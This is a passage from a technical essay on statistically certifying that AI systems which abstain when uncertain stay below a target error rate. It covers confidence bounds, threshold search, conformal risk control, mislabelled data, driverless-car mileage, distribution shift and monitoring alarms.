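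Kotte compared the last three bounds on 716 combinations of language model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets from 5% to 20% and δ = 10%. Hoeffding's inequality certified a threshold in 51 of them, empirical Bernstein in 72 and betting in 80. No certified threshold had an error rate above its target on the test data. Betting's advantage was largest when labels were scarce. With a tenth of the calibration data, it certified 4.2% of the combinations, compared with 1.9% for Bernstein and 1.1% for Hoeffding. At targets of 30% and 40%, Hoeffding certified slightly more combinations than either of the others.

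These differences look modest because the targets were lenient. When the sample contains no errors, Hoeffding's inequality needs roughly 1/(2α) times as many cases as the exact bound for a target error rate α, or about 2.5 times as many at 20% and 500 times as many at 0.1%. A team that has always used Hoeffding's inequality at lenient targets may wrongly conclude that it can't certify a strict target. However, a better bound doesn't improve a poor model or score. Of the 628 combinations in which the losses varied most, no bound certified more than eight.

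### The price of searching for a threshold

The calculation so far assumes that the threshold was fixed before the test. Operators usually want to choose the threshold using the calibration set, which changes the calculation. By chance, any candidate threshold can have a lower error rate on that set than its true rate, and an operator who tries many and keeps the most convenient one will tend to pick one of these.

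Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a method that accounts for this, which they call selection with guaranteed risk. It takes a trained model, a confidence score, a target α, a value for δ and m labelled cases, and works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle case, so that the system answers the more confident half.
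3. Count the errors among those answers and calculate the exact binomial bound, using δ/k instead of δ, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
4. If the bound is below α, lower the threshold to halfway through the remaining less confident cases. Otherwise, raise it to halfway through the remaining more confident ones.
5. Repeat the last two steps until there have been k tests, and return the final threshold with its bound.

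Each test halves the range, so k tests are enough to search all m cases. Each test is wrong with probability at most δ/k, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ. With 10,000 labelled cases, k is 14, and certifying a 0.1% error rate at 95% confidence takes 5,632 error-free answers instead of the 2,995 required by the zero-error rule. With a million labelled cases, k is 20, and the number needed is about double that of the zero-error rule. The number of error-free answers needed therefore grows slowly as m increases.

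Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on photographs with δ = 0.1%. On a collection with ten categories, a network that was right 93.5% of the time could answer 79% of the images with a certified error rate of 1%. On ImageNet, which is much harder, another network could answer 59% of the images with a certified rate of 2%, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. In every test they list, the error rate on new images stayed below the bound. The lowest target they tried was 1%. They had about 5,000 images to calibrate with for the ten-category collection, and even 5,000 error-free answers could not have certified a rate below 0.19% at δ = 0.1%.

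At low targets, the search can fail even when the model makes no errors. Suppose the operator has 10,000 labelled cases, the target is 0.1% at 95% confidence, and the model gets every case right. The first test covers the 5,000 most confident cases and gives a bound of 0.113%, which is above the target. The method then raises the threshold, so every later test has fewer cases and a looser bound. It ends without a certificate, although a test on all 10,000 cases would have certified 0.056%. The method shrinks the sample after any failed test, whether the test had too many errors or too few cases.

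*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the search for a threshold as a test of many hypotheses at once. For each candidate threshold, the hypothesis is that selective risk exceeds α. The operator calculates a p-value, the chance of finding as few errors as the calibration set contains if the risk were exactly α, and keeps the thresholds whose p-values are small enough. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, requires a p-value of at most δ/N when there are N candidates. With 1,001 evenly spaced thresholds, certifying 0.1% at 95% confidence would take about 9,900 error-free answers.

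Fixed-sequence testing removes the need to correct for testing several thresholds. The operator orders the thresholds before looking at the labels, normally from strictest to loosest, then tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. A false certificate is possible only if the first unsafe threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The operator therefore needs only 2,995 error-free answers to certify a threshold, whether the sequence contains one threshold or a thousand.

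The sequence must also start at a threshold with enough answers. At the strictest thresholds the system answers only a few cases, so the first test fails for lack of data and the sequence ends there. In their ImageNet experiment, which had a target of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds with fewer than 25 answers. For a target of 0.1%, the sequence should start at a threshold with at least 2,995 answers, which the operator can choose beforehand from the scores of separate, unlabelled inputs. This minimum limits the operator if the model makes confident errors, because raising the threshold above an error near the top of the ranking would leave too few answers to test.

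The correction for testing several thresholds is easy to leave out. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for K thresholds chosen in advance, each tested at δ/K. But their published algorithm tests every score in the calibration set as a threshold at the full δ and keeps the loosest one that passes, and the proof doesn't cover this procedure.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control needs fewer cases because it promises less. In the version that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) describe in *Conformal Risk Control*, the operator defines a loss for each input, which can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Here the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. The operator then picks the lowest threshold at which

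(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n counts all calibration inputs, including those on which the system abstains. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next input will be an error. If the next input is equally likely to fall anywhere among the n + 1 cases, its expected loss is at most α.

With no errors, the rule reduces to 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so 999 inputs are enough for a target of 0.1%, a third of the number the zero-error rule requires. But the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the expected loss is an average over calibration sets as well as over the next input. Some calibration sets give a threshold that is too low and others one that is too high, and only the average loss has to meet the target.

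A threshold chosen from a single calibration set can miss its target error rate. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 0.1%, the rule puts the threshold just above the highest-scoring wrong answer in the set. If no scores tie and the model makes errors often enough for the set to contain some, the true error rate averages 0.1% over many calibration sets, but it is above 0.1% for 37% of them and above 0.3% for 5%. An operator with one calibration set cannot tell whether that set is among the 37%.

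Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same spread at a lenient target. They set a threshold for marking polyps in medical images so as to miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels on average, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, the miss rate was above 10% in about 45% of the splits. Part of the spread comes from the limited number of test images.

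An average guarantee may suit a company that calibrates hundreds of separate systems and cares about their total errors. For a single safety-critical system, a certificate is more relevant. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) improves on any valid rule that gives an average guarantee, but it still controls the expected loss.

### Errors per input and errors per answer

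The loss in conformal risk control, like Chow's error rate, counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs, whereas selective risk counts them as a share of the inputs the system answers. If a system answers 10% of its inputs and gives wrong answers on 0.1% of all inputs, its selective risk is 1%.

The share of harmful actions among all those an AI agent proposes is easy to confuse with the share among those it carries out. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) use conformal risk control in *CORA* to decide which actions an agent may carry out on a phone without asking the user. They write that a limit of 0.01 keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous actions on average. But their formula divides the harmful actions by all the actions the agent proposes, including those the system blocks. If the system lets through a fifth of the proposals, up to 5% of the actions the agent carries out could be harmful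 without breaking the limit.

Conformal risk control can't simply replace errors per input with selective risk, the error rate among answered inputs. Raising the threshold never increases errors per input, but it can increase selective risk, as it did in the table of ten answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise this way, their rule can miss the target by almost any amount.

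Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gets around the changing denominator with a different loss: 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and α for an abstention. The average of this loss is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. The loss still doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises, so the guarantee needs an extra allowance of

2(1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

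for any α below one half. K measures how far the threshold can move, counted in calibration cases, when a single case drops out. With a good ranking it should be small. Even if E[K] is only 1, 10,000 calibration cases leave an allowance of 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of a 0.1% target. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out that an allowance in this loss has to be divided by coverage to get its effect on selective risk. For a system that answers a tenth of its inputs, it would be 0.2 percentage points, or twice the target.

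Wang and colleagues also found an error in an earlier method that was supposed to control selective risk without any allowance. That method answers as many inputs as possible while keeping

wrong answers − α · (answers given) ≤ −1

in the calibration set. At a target of 20%, this permits five answers with no errors, ten with one error, and so on. Their counterexample is a model whose inputs, sorted from most to least confident, fall into four groups. It is right on the first 10%, wrong on the next 10%, right on the next 40% and wrong on the last 40%. A system that meets the 20% target can answer at most the top 12.5% of inputs, or between 50% and 62.5% of them.

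With 25 calibration cases, the method abstains on every input for 54% of calibration sets. Averaged over all calibration sets, it answers 26% of new inputs, and 20.8% of its answers are wrong. These figures are exact, so the excess over 20% isn't due to chance. The same system answers only 5.4% of all inputs wrongly, so it would easily satisfy a 20% limit on wrong answers per input, which is the kind of limit conformal risk control provides.

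The method fails because it uses the calibration set twice. In some sets, the second group happens to contain few cases and the third many, so the method goes too far into the last group, where every answer is wrong. New inputs don't repeat that coincidence. The excess is small, and Wang and colleagues don't suggest it occurs with every model, but a system with a 20% guarantee should not exceed 20% on average at all.

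Their remedy starts from a strict threshold that separate data have shown to be safe by some margin, then loosens it by a limited number of calibration cases. At a target error rate of 20%, the four language models they tested on TriviaQA answered between 0.4% and 39% of the questions. The margin can't be larger than the target α, so at a target of 0.1%, loosening the threshold by even one case takes about a thousand calibration cases, in addition to those used to establish the margin. The guarantee also still holds only on average over calibration sets. For very low targets, a fixed threshold or a fixed sequence with the exact binomial bound is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee.

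### When the labels are wrong

All of these methods assume that the labels are right. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked the labels in samples from fifteen popular tests of language models. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model disagreed with the label. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, had a wrong label or were badly written. In the reading comprehension tests, they found problems with up to 30% of the questions.

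Bad questions accounted for 48% of the models' apparent errors on GSM8K and 77% on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. Genuine errors remained in both sets after cleaning. Before cleaning, the labels were too unreliable to distinguish a model that was always right from one that was wrong a few per cent of the time.

When the target error rate is very low, a much smaller share of wrong labels is enough to spoil the test. Suppose a system never makes a mistake, but 0.5% of the labels are wrong. Among 2,995 answers, the operator would find about 15 apparent errors, and the chance of finding none is about one in three million. The operator can correct for this at moderate cost by having experts re-examine the 15 disagreements.

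Wrong labels that match wrong answers do more harm, because no disagreement draws attention to them. This can happen when the labellers share a common misconception with the model, or when they used a similar model to help them. Let ν be the share of answers for which the label is wrong but agrees with the system. Then

true selective risk ≤ measured selective risk + ν.

If ν is 0.5%, a certificate for 0.1% allows a true selective risk of up to 0.6%. Re-examining only the disagreements lowers the measured risk but does not change ν. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their cleaning. They did not inspect questions where every model agreed with a bad label, so the number of bad questions they found is a lower bound.

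Putting a limit on ν requires checking labels that agree with the system, and the zero-error rule applies to that check too. To show with 95% confidence that ν is below 0.1%, a more reliable expert must check a random sample of 2,995 answers and find no wrong label that matches the system's answer. Such experts also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with another team's on 100 mathematics questions that both teams had checked. The corrections differed on one question, where an expert on the other team had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A second expert catches fewer of these mistakes if the same questions mislead both, as happens with pairs of models.

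Cleaning a test is slow, and the cleaned tests are small. The corrected GSM8K sample has 274 questions. If a model answered all of them correctly, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate on such questions is below 1.1%.

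## Estimating rare errors without millions of labelled cases

Few operators can label as many cases as the zero-error rule requires for a target much below one error in 10,000. Engineers who build flight-control software faced the same problem decades ago. Several methods need fewer labels, but each assumes something about the errors that the missing labels would have revealed.

### The argument from flight-control software

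In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight. At a constant failure rate, that limit is an average of one failure per 10¹⁰ hours. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the program running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. By the zero-error rule, showing with 95% confidence that the program meets the limit would take three times as long, with no failures.

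Testing takes less time for a system that receives few inputs, provided that each test is quick. At a tenth of a second per test, a program that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing. Many AI systems receive inputs slowly. For example, a diagnostic tool may be used on a few dozen patients a day. But 1.3 years of such tests requires about 417 million inputs, and the tester has to know the right answer to every one.

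Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to shorten the test. Reliability growth models fit a trend to a program's failure rate as programmers fix its bugs, then extrapolate that trend. In one experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

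The other way is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two of them fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But no feasible test can confirm that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and joint failures occur 10⁻⁷ times per hour, hundreds of times the rate that independence predicts. A century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Language models also share more errors than chance would produce. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either relax the requirement to a failure rate they can test or give up measuring the failure rate.

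Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which turns a prior belief and a test result into an updated belief. They described the prior belief about the failure rate by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ.

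For an observer with no prior knowledge, this becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure then gives even odds of surviving another thousand, so even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

A good record with earlier projects provides limited evidence that the next system will be reliable. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such evidence with testing would only slightly raise the reliability that engineers can demonstrate. Even if engineers built a system that met a target of 10⁻⁹, they would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

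They advised designing plants and vehicles so that no single program has to be that reliable. Draft British guidance for nuclear plants took this approach and never allowed a claim better than 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for safety-critical software. Testing can demonstrate that rate with about 30,000 demands without a failure. The argument therefore rules out demonstrating 10⁻⁹ by testing alone, but not certifying an AI system for an error rate of 0.1% or even 0.01%.

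### Starting from prior evidence

Littlewood and Strigini's formula needs a complete prior distribution, and the result can depend on parts of it that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one statement from the assessor: with probability θ, the selective risk is at most ε, a rate somewhat better than the target α. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. That prior puts probability θ on a risk of exactly ε and the rest just above α, where a system misses the target but is most likely to pass the test. After n error-free answers, the probability that the system meets its target is at least

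θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − α)ⁿ].

The table shows how many error-free answers raise this to 95% when α is 0.1% and ε is 0.01%.

| Prior probability θ that the risk is at most 0.01% | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs no fewer answers than the 2,995 required by the zero-error rule, although the two guarantees differ in meaning. One who is already 95% sure needs no test. For priors between these two, the number of cases falls by a constant factor, so it still grows tenfold with each tenfold cut in α and ε. At a target of 10⁻⁹, an assessor with a 90% prior must still check 830 million cases.

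The prior also needs evidence to support it. By the rule for development methods, eight earlier systems that all had a risk below 0.01% would justify a θ of 90% for a ninth of the same kind. Confirming that risk would have taken about 30,000 error-free answers for each of the eight. A formal proof might support a high θ for a small control program with less effort, but it is hard to see what could support one for a language model that is known to make confident errors.

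### Sampling where errors are likely

An operator can also spend the labels where errors are most likely and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. Let p(x) be how often an input of a given kind occurs in use and q(x) how often it occurs in the sample. If eᵢ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the estimate from n labelled answers is

R̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · eᵢ.

The weight p/q reduces the influence of inputs the operator oversampled. The estimate is right on average for any choice of q, as long as q is above zero wherever an error can occur.

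Suppose a system has given a million answers and a second model disagrees with 10,000 of them. The operator can afford to label 2,000 answers and chooses half of them from the disputed ones. Unknown to the operator, 450 disputed answers and 500 undisputed ones are wrong, so the true selective risk is 0.095%.

| Group | Answers | Labels | Weight | Errors expected in the sample | Contribution to the estimate |
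|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 45 | 0.045% |
| Undisputed | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1.98 | 0.5 | 0.05% |

This sample can give a misleading estimate even though it finds 45 errors, compared with about two in a plain random sample of 2,000. In about 60% of such tests, the 1,000 undisputed answers in the sample contain no errors. The operator then typically estimates a risk of 0.045%, less than half the true rate, with a margin of error of about 0.013 percentage points. If one undisputed error does turn up, it counts as 990 errors in the million, and the estimate jumps to 0.144%.

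The 500 undisputed errors are the confident ones, where both models give the same wrong answer. The operator would never have found them by labelling only disputed answers. To show with 95% confidence that undisputed answers add less than 0.05% to the error rate, the operator must label about 5,900 of them and find no errors. That is almost as many labels as the zero-error rule requires for the whole system. Oversampling therefore saves labels only when the operator has other evidence that the undisputed answers are nearly free of errors, such as a proof checker that has passed them.

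### Machine labels with a human correction

Prediction-powered inference uses a model as a judge to label a very large number of answers, and a few human labels to measure the judge's bias. The estimate of selective risk is

R̂ = (share of all answers that the judge marks wrong) + (share of the human-checked answers that are wrong − share of the same answers that the judge marks wrong).

If the judge is too lenient, the human-checked sample shows by how much, and the second term adds the difference back. As with reweighting, the estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is. But with many machine labels, the spread of the estimate depends on how often the judge and the human disagree. When errors are rare, reaching a given precision takes about d/R times as many human labels as human labelling alone, where d is the rate of disagreement and R is the selective risk.

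Suppose the true risk is 0.1% and a judge catches 80% of the errors. If the judge also wrongly marks 0.02% of the right answers, d is 0.04%, and the operator needs 40% of the usual number of human labels. If it wrongly marks 1% of the right answers, still good by most standards, d is 1.02%, and the operator needs ten times the usual number. A refinement that gives the judge less weight when it is uninformative avoids the extra labelling, but saves only about 6% of the labels.

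The method thus helps only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system it is judging. An operator with such a judge would do better to withhold every answer it marks wrong, which would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.02% and lower coverage by only a tenth of a percent. Because the judge marked all the remaining wrong answers right, the operator would have to measure those errors with human labels alone.

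Mistakes that the judge shares with the system cause the same problem here as in reweighting. If the judge misses errors in 0.02% of answers, a human-checked sample of 2,000 answers has a 67% chance of containing none of those errors, in which case the correction term leaves them out.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that are too rare to occur in a test. Most of their experiments used requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, which a model should refuse. For each request, they calculated the probability of a harmful output instead of just recording whether the model complied once. That probability can be informative even when it is one in a million.

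Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds. They assumed that, for large n, −ln Q(n) shrinks as a power of n, a pattern that statistical theory predicts for the extremes of many distributions. They fitted this curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extended it. For example, if one request in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴, −ln Q(n) falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the assumed pattern, it falls by a third again each time n grows tenfold, so the worst request in 10,000 would have a probability of 0.2% and the worst in 100,000 would have a probability of 1.7%.

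Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts by using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, was too low 72% of the time. Their forecasts of how often requests exceed a given probability, which is closer to an error rate, were off by a factor of six or seven on average.

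That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a problem deserves attention before release. It is too coarse to certify a system's error rate, since a system forecast to fail 0.01% of the time could easily fail 0.06% of the time. The tests also drew both sets of requests from the same source and never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand.

To apply the method to wrong answers, an operator would need the right answer to each test question and an estimate of how often the model gives a wrong answer that passes the threshold. The forecast then assumes that the worst questions in use continue the trend of the worst ones in the test, but confident errors may not follow that trend. In the earlier example of a million questions, the model always got 1,000 wrong and was right half the time on another 10,000. A test of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of including none that the model always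 gets wrong. The highest error probabilities in the test would then all be about 0.5, and a curve fitted to them would not predict a separate group of questions with an error probability of 1.

Developers can also search for failures directly, for example by optimising a prompt until the model misbehaves. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to matter in use, and may miss others because it tries the wrong kinds of prompt. It also gives no failure rate, because the operator doesn't know how often the prompts it finds would occur in use.

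### Evidence from miles driven

Driving allows a more direct approach, because crashes usually come to light without anyone labelling the drive, whereas a wrong loan decision or a missed tumour may not. Kalra and Paddock (2016) treated each mile as a case in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-error rule, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

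Showing that the cars are safer than people takes far more driving. If their true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so it would take 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than people's, and 161 million miles to detect a rate 20% lower. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety before release by test driving alone.

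The driverless taxi company Waymo has since collected those miles in service, with its cars driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences, except for the expected number of deaths, which uses the national rate from Kalra and Paddock.

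| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Death | about 3 | no separate figure | – |

This mileage is enough to show that the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they drive. They had only three serious crashes, but human drivers would have had 58. The 95% upper limit for a count of three is 7.75, which gives 0.029 serious crashes per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. Only a very large flaw in the comparison could reverse that result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles and found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than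 human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

The evidence from single cities can be much weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

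The evidence on deaths is still inconclusive. Waymo's total is just short of the 275 million miles required if nobody has died. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them separately.

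All of these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update can invalidate earlier experience, and so can every change in road conditions. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each, and relies on separate safety checks before each release. The pooled record is good evidence that Waymo's process for producing releases has worked so far, but weaker evidence about the release now on the road. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same difficulty about a single bug fix, which can introduce a fault worse than the old one.

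The fleet's size determines how soon a bad release could be detected. Waymo (2026) had reported a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the cars drove roughly 4 million miles a week in the following quarter. If the company updated the software weekly, each release would have about 15 injury crashes at the human rate and about three at Waymo's own. The company could probably tell within the week if a release drove as badly as people do. But at the human rate, those 4 million miles would bring less than one serious crash and about 0.04 deaths. To reach 275 million miles on one release, the company would have to leave the software unchanged for about 16 months.

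## What happens to the guarantee when the cases change

Every certificate rests on the assumption that the cases a system handles in use come from the same distribution as those in its calibration set. A software update can break this assumption by changing the system. The assumption also fails if the cases change while the system stays the same, and the certificate won't show this because it describes only cases the operator has already collected.

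### How a rare type of case can break a certificate

Suppose that 0.1% of the answers in a hospital's calibration set are about scans from a new type of scanner. The system is as confident in these answers as in the rest, but 10% of them are wrong, compared with 0.02% of the rest. The hospital then buys more of the new scanners, and their share of the answers grows to 2%.

| Source of the scan | Error rate | Share of answers at calibration | Share of answers in use |
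|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 10% | 0.1% | 2% |
| All others | 0.02% | 99.9% | 98% |
| Selective risk | | 0.03% | 0.22% |

Selective risk is each kind of scan's share multiplied by its error rate, summed over both kinds. It has risen sevenfold because the shares have changed, although the system is no worse at reading either kind.

The certificate was sound when the hospital obtained it. A calibration set of 10,000 answers would contain about three errors, few enough to put selective risk below 0.078% with 95% confidence and so meet a target of 0.1%. Only ten of those answers would concern the new scanner, and there is a 35% chance that all ten would be right.

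An operator can allow for such changes in advance. If no type of case becomes more than w times as common, and the error rate within each type stays the same, selective risk grows by at most a factor of w. To stay below 0.1% when any type may become twenty times as common, the system needs a certificate for 0.005%, which takes about 60,000 error-free answers instead of 2,995.

This margin doesn't help if the right answers change. When a new tax rule reverses the answer to 1% of the questions a system receives, its old answers to those questions become wrong, but its confidence scores stay the same.

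### How far thresholds miss after a change

The operator can also cause the change by rewriting the prompt. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a threshold for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions, with a target error rate of 10%. With the original prompt, the error rate on answered questions was 7.3%. It rose to 20.3% when they kept the threshold but switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A new threshold brought it down to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Switching to a more formal wording had little effect.

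A change in the cases can also mean that no confidence threshold keeps the error rate low enough. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a very small Qwen model to choose from a list of options, then tested it on two unfamiliar tasks, sorting bank customers' requests and sorting financial news. Even among the most confident 5% of answers, 30–60% were wrong. In another test, they removed the right option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong, and their system still answered about 60% of the questions.

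Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. Some models picked out names in text, going from newspaper articles to social media or Wikipedia. Others answered questions, going from trivia to questions that people had typed into Google. The target error rate was again 10%. A fixed threshold missed it in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the system answered almost nothing. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model going from trivia to Google questions, 44% of the answers were wrong.

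These transfers were a harsh test. Without abstaining, the models had error rates of 40% to 84% on the new data, so meeting the target would have meant refusing at least 33% to 82% of the inputs, even with a perfect ranking. The results show how badly an old threshold can fail when nobody has checked it on the new cases, but they don't show how often a modest change would push the error rate above the target.

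### Adaptive thresholds

An adaptive threshold moves in response to the system's mistakes. After each case, the usual kind of update is

τ_new = τ_old + γ(e − α),

where e is 1 if the system gave a wrong answer and 0 if it gave a right one or abstained, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1%, an error raises the threshold by 0.999γ and any other case lowers it by 0.001γ. The threshold therefore holds steady when the system makes one error per thousand inputs.

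Adding up the steps over T cases gives

errors per input = α + (τ_end − τ_start) / (γT).

If the threshold stays between 0 and 1, the last term is at most 1/(γT). With a step size of 0.01, the error rate over 100,000 cases could still be 0.2%, twice the target. The error rate in the formula is also per input, so selective risk can be even higher.

Kotte tried seven step sizes, and each missed the 10% target in 14 of the 16 transfers. For the Qwen model that moved to Google questions, 73% of answers were wrong with the adaptive threshold, compared with 44% with the fixed one. Part of the failure may come from the update rule, which Kotte prints with the sign reversed, so an error lowers the threshold and the system answers more. Such a rule would tend to push the threshold to one extreme or the other. With a step size of 0.01, the system abstained on at most 10% of inputs in eight runs and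 on at least 75% in five. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against adaptive thresholds that move in the right direction.

Even with the right sign, the update counts every withheld case as free of error, so after a mistake the threshold gradually falls until the system is again answering the kind of case it got wrong. If feedback comes only from the answers the system gives, the only way to test whether it would still get those cases wrong is to let it answer them, which risks another error.

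Kotte proves this. The system must decide whether to answer before it knows whether the answer is right. An adversary who controls the cases can make the first answer wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%, so only a system that never answers can guarantee that its error rate always stays below the target. This holds even if the system learns the right answer to every past case, because the change could begin with its next answer. Such full feedback does let the system learn from cases it declined to answer.

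Kotte's alternative uses full feedback in this way. For each possible threshold, a monitor keeps an upper bound on the error rate of all past cases that scored above it, including those whose answers the system withheld. The system answers a case only if it scores above a threshold whose bound is below the target error rate. It met the target in all 16 transfers. On easier data, it answered 65–97% of the inputs, though the target for one of these datasets was 40%. The bound resembles Hoeffding's inequality, so a target of 0.1% would require more than 1.5 million error-free cases before the first answer.

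When people handle the withheld cases, they routinely label only those cases, but the adaptive method needs labels for the cases the system answers. Checking every answer would provide them, but it would remove most of the benefit of automation. It takes less work to check a random sample of answers and raise an alarm if the sample contains too many errors.

### Checking after every case

An operator who recalculates an ordinary certificate after every new case gets many chances to pass by luck. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that if the operator keeps resetting the threshold this way as the calibration set grows, the true error rate will almost certainly exceed the target infinitely often.

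Their remedy is a larger safety margin, which shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n) as the number of cases n grows. With 95% confidence, the error rate then stays below the target at every size of the calibration set. By their formula, a system limited to errors on 0.1% of inputs needs about 7,200 error-free cases before it can give any answers, 2.4 times as many as a single test requires. The guarantee still assumes that all cases come from the same distribution, or that the operator knows exactly how their frequencies have changed, so it doesn't detect a change.

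An alarm can use the betting method from certification in reverse, by betting on errors. Suppose that the normal error rate is at most 0.01% and the operator wants to know if it rises to 0.1%. The stake starts at 1, and each checked answer multiplies it by

1 + 9(r − 0.0001),

where r is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An error multiplies the stake by about ten, and a right answer shrinks it by 0.09%. The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20. If the error rate never exceeds 0.01%, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most 5%, however often the operator looks.

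If the rate jumps to 0.1% just as the monitor starts, two errors within the first 1,800 or so checked answers are enough to trigger the alarm, which happens 53% of the time. On average, the alarm takes about 2,750 checked answers. No method could be much faster, because errors still come only once in a thousand answers and a single error could be chance. For a system that gives a million answers a year, the average delay depends on how many of them people check:

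| Share of answers checked | Time until the alarm | Wrong answers given by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day | 3 |
| 10% | 10 days | 28 |
| 1% | 100 days | 275 |

The delay is longer if the monitor has been running for a while, because the stake shrinks while the error rate is low. After 10,000 checked answers with one error, the stake has fallen to about 0.001, and the average wait for an alarm after the jump is about 7,500 checked answers. The operator can prevent this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But then the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds, and a system whose error rate is still 0.01% will set off the alarm about once every 70,000 checked answers.

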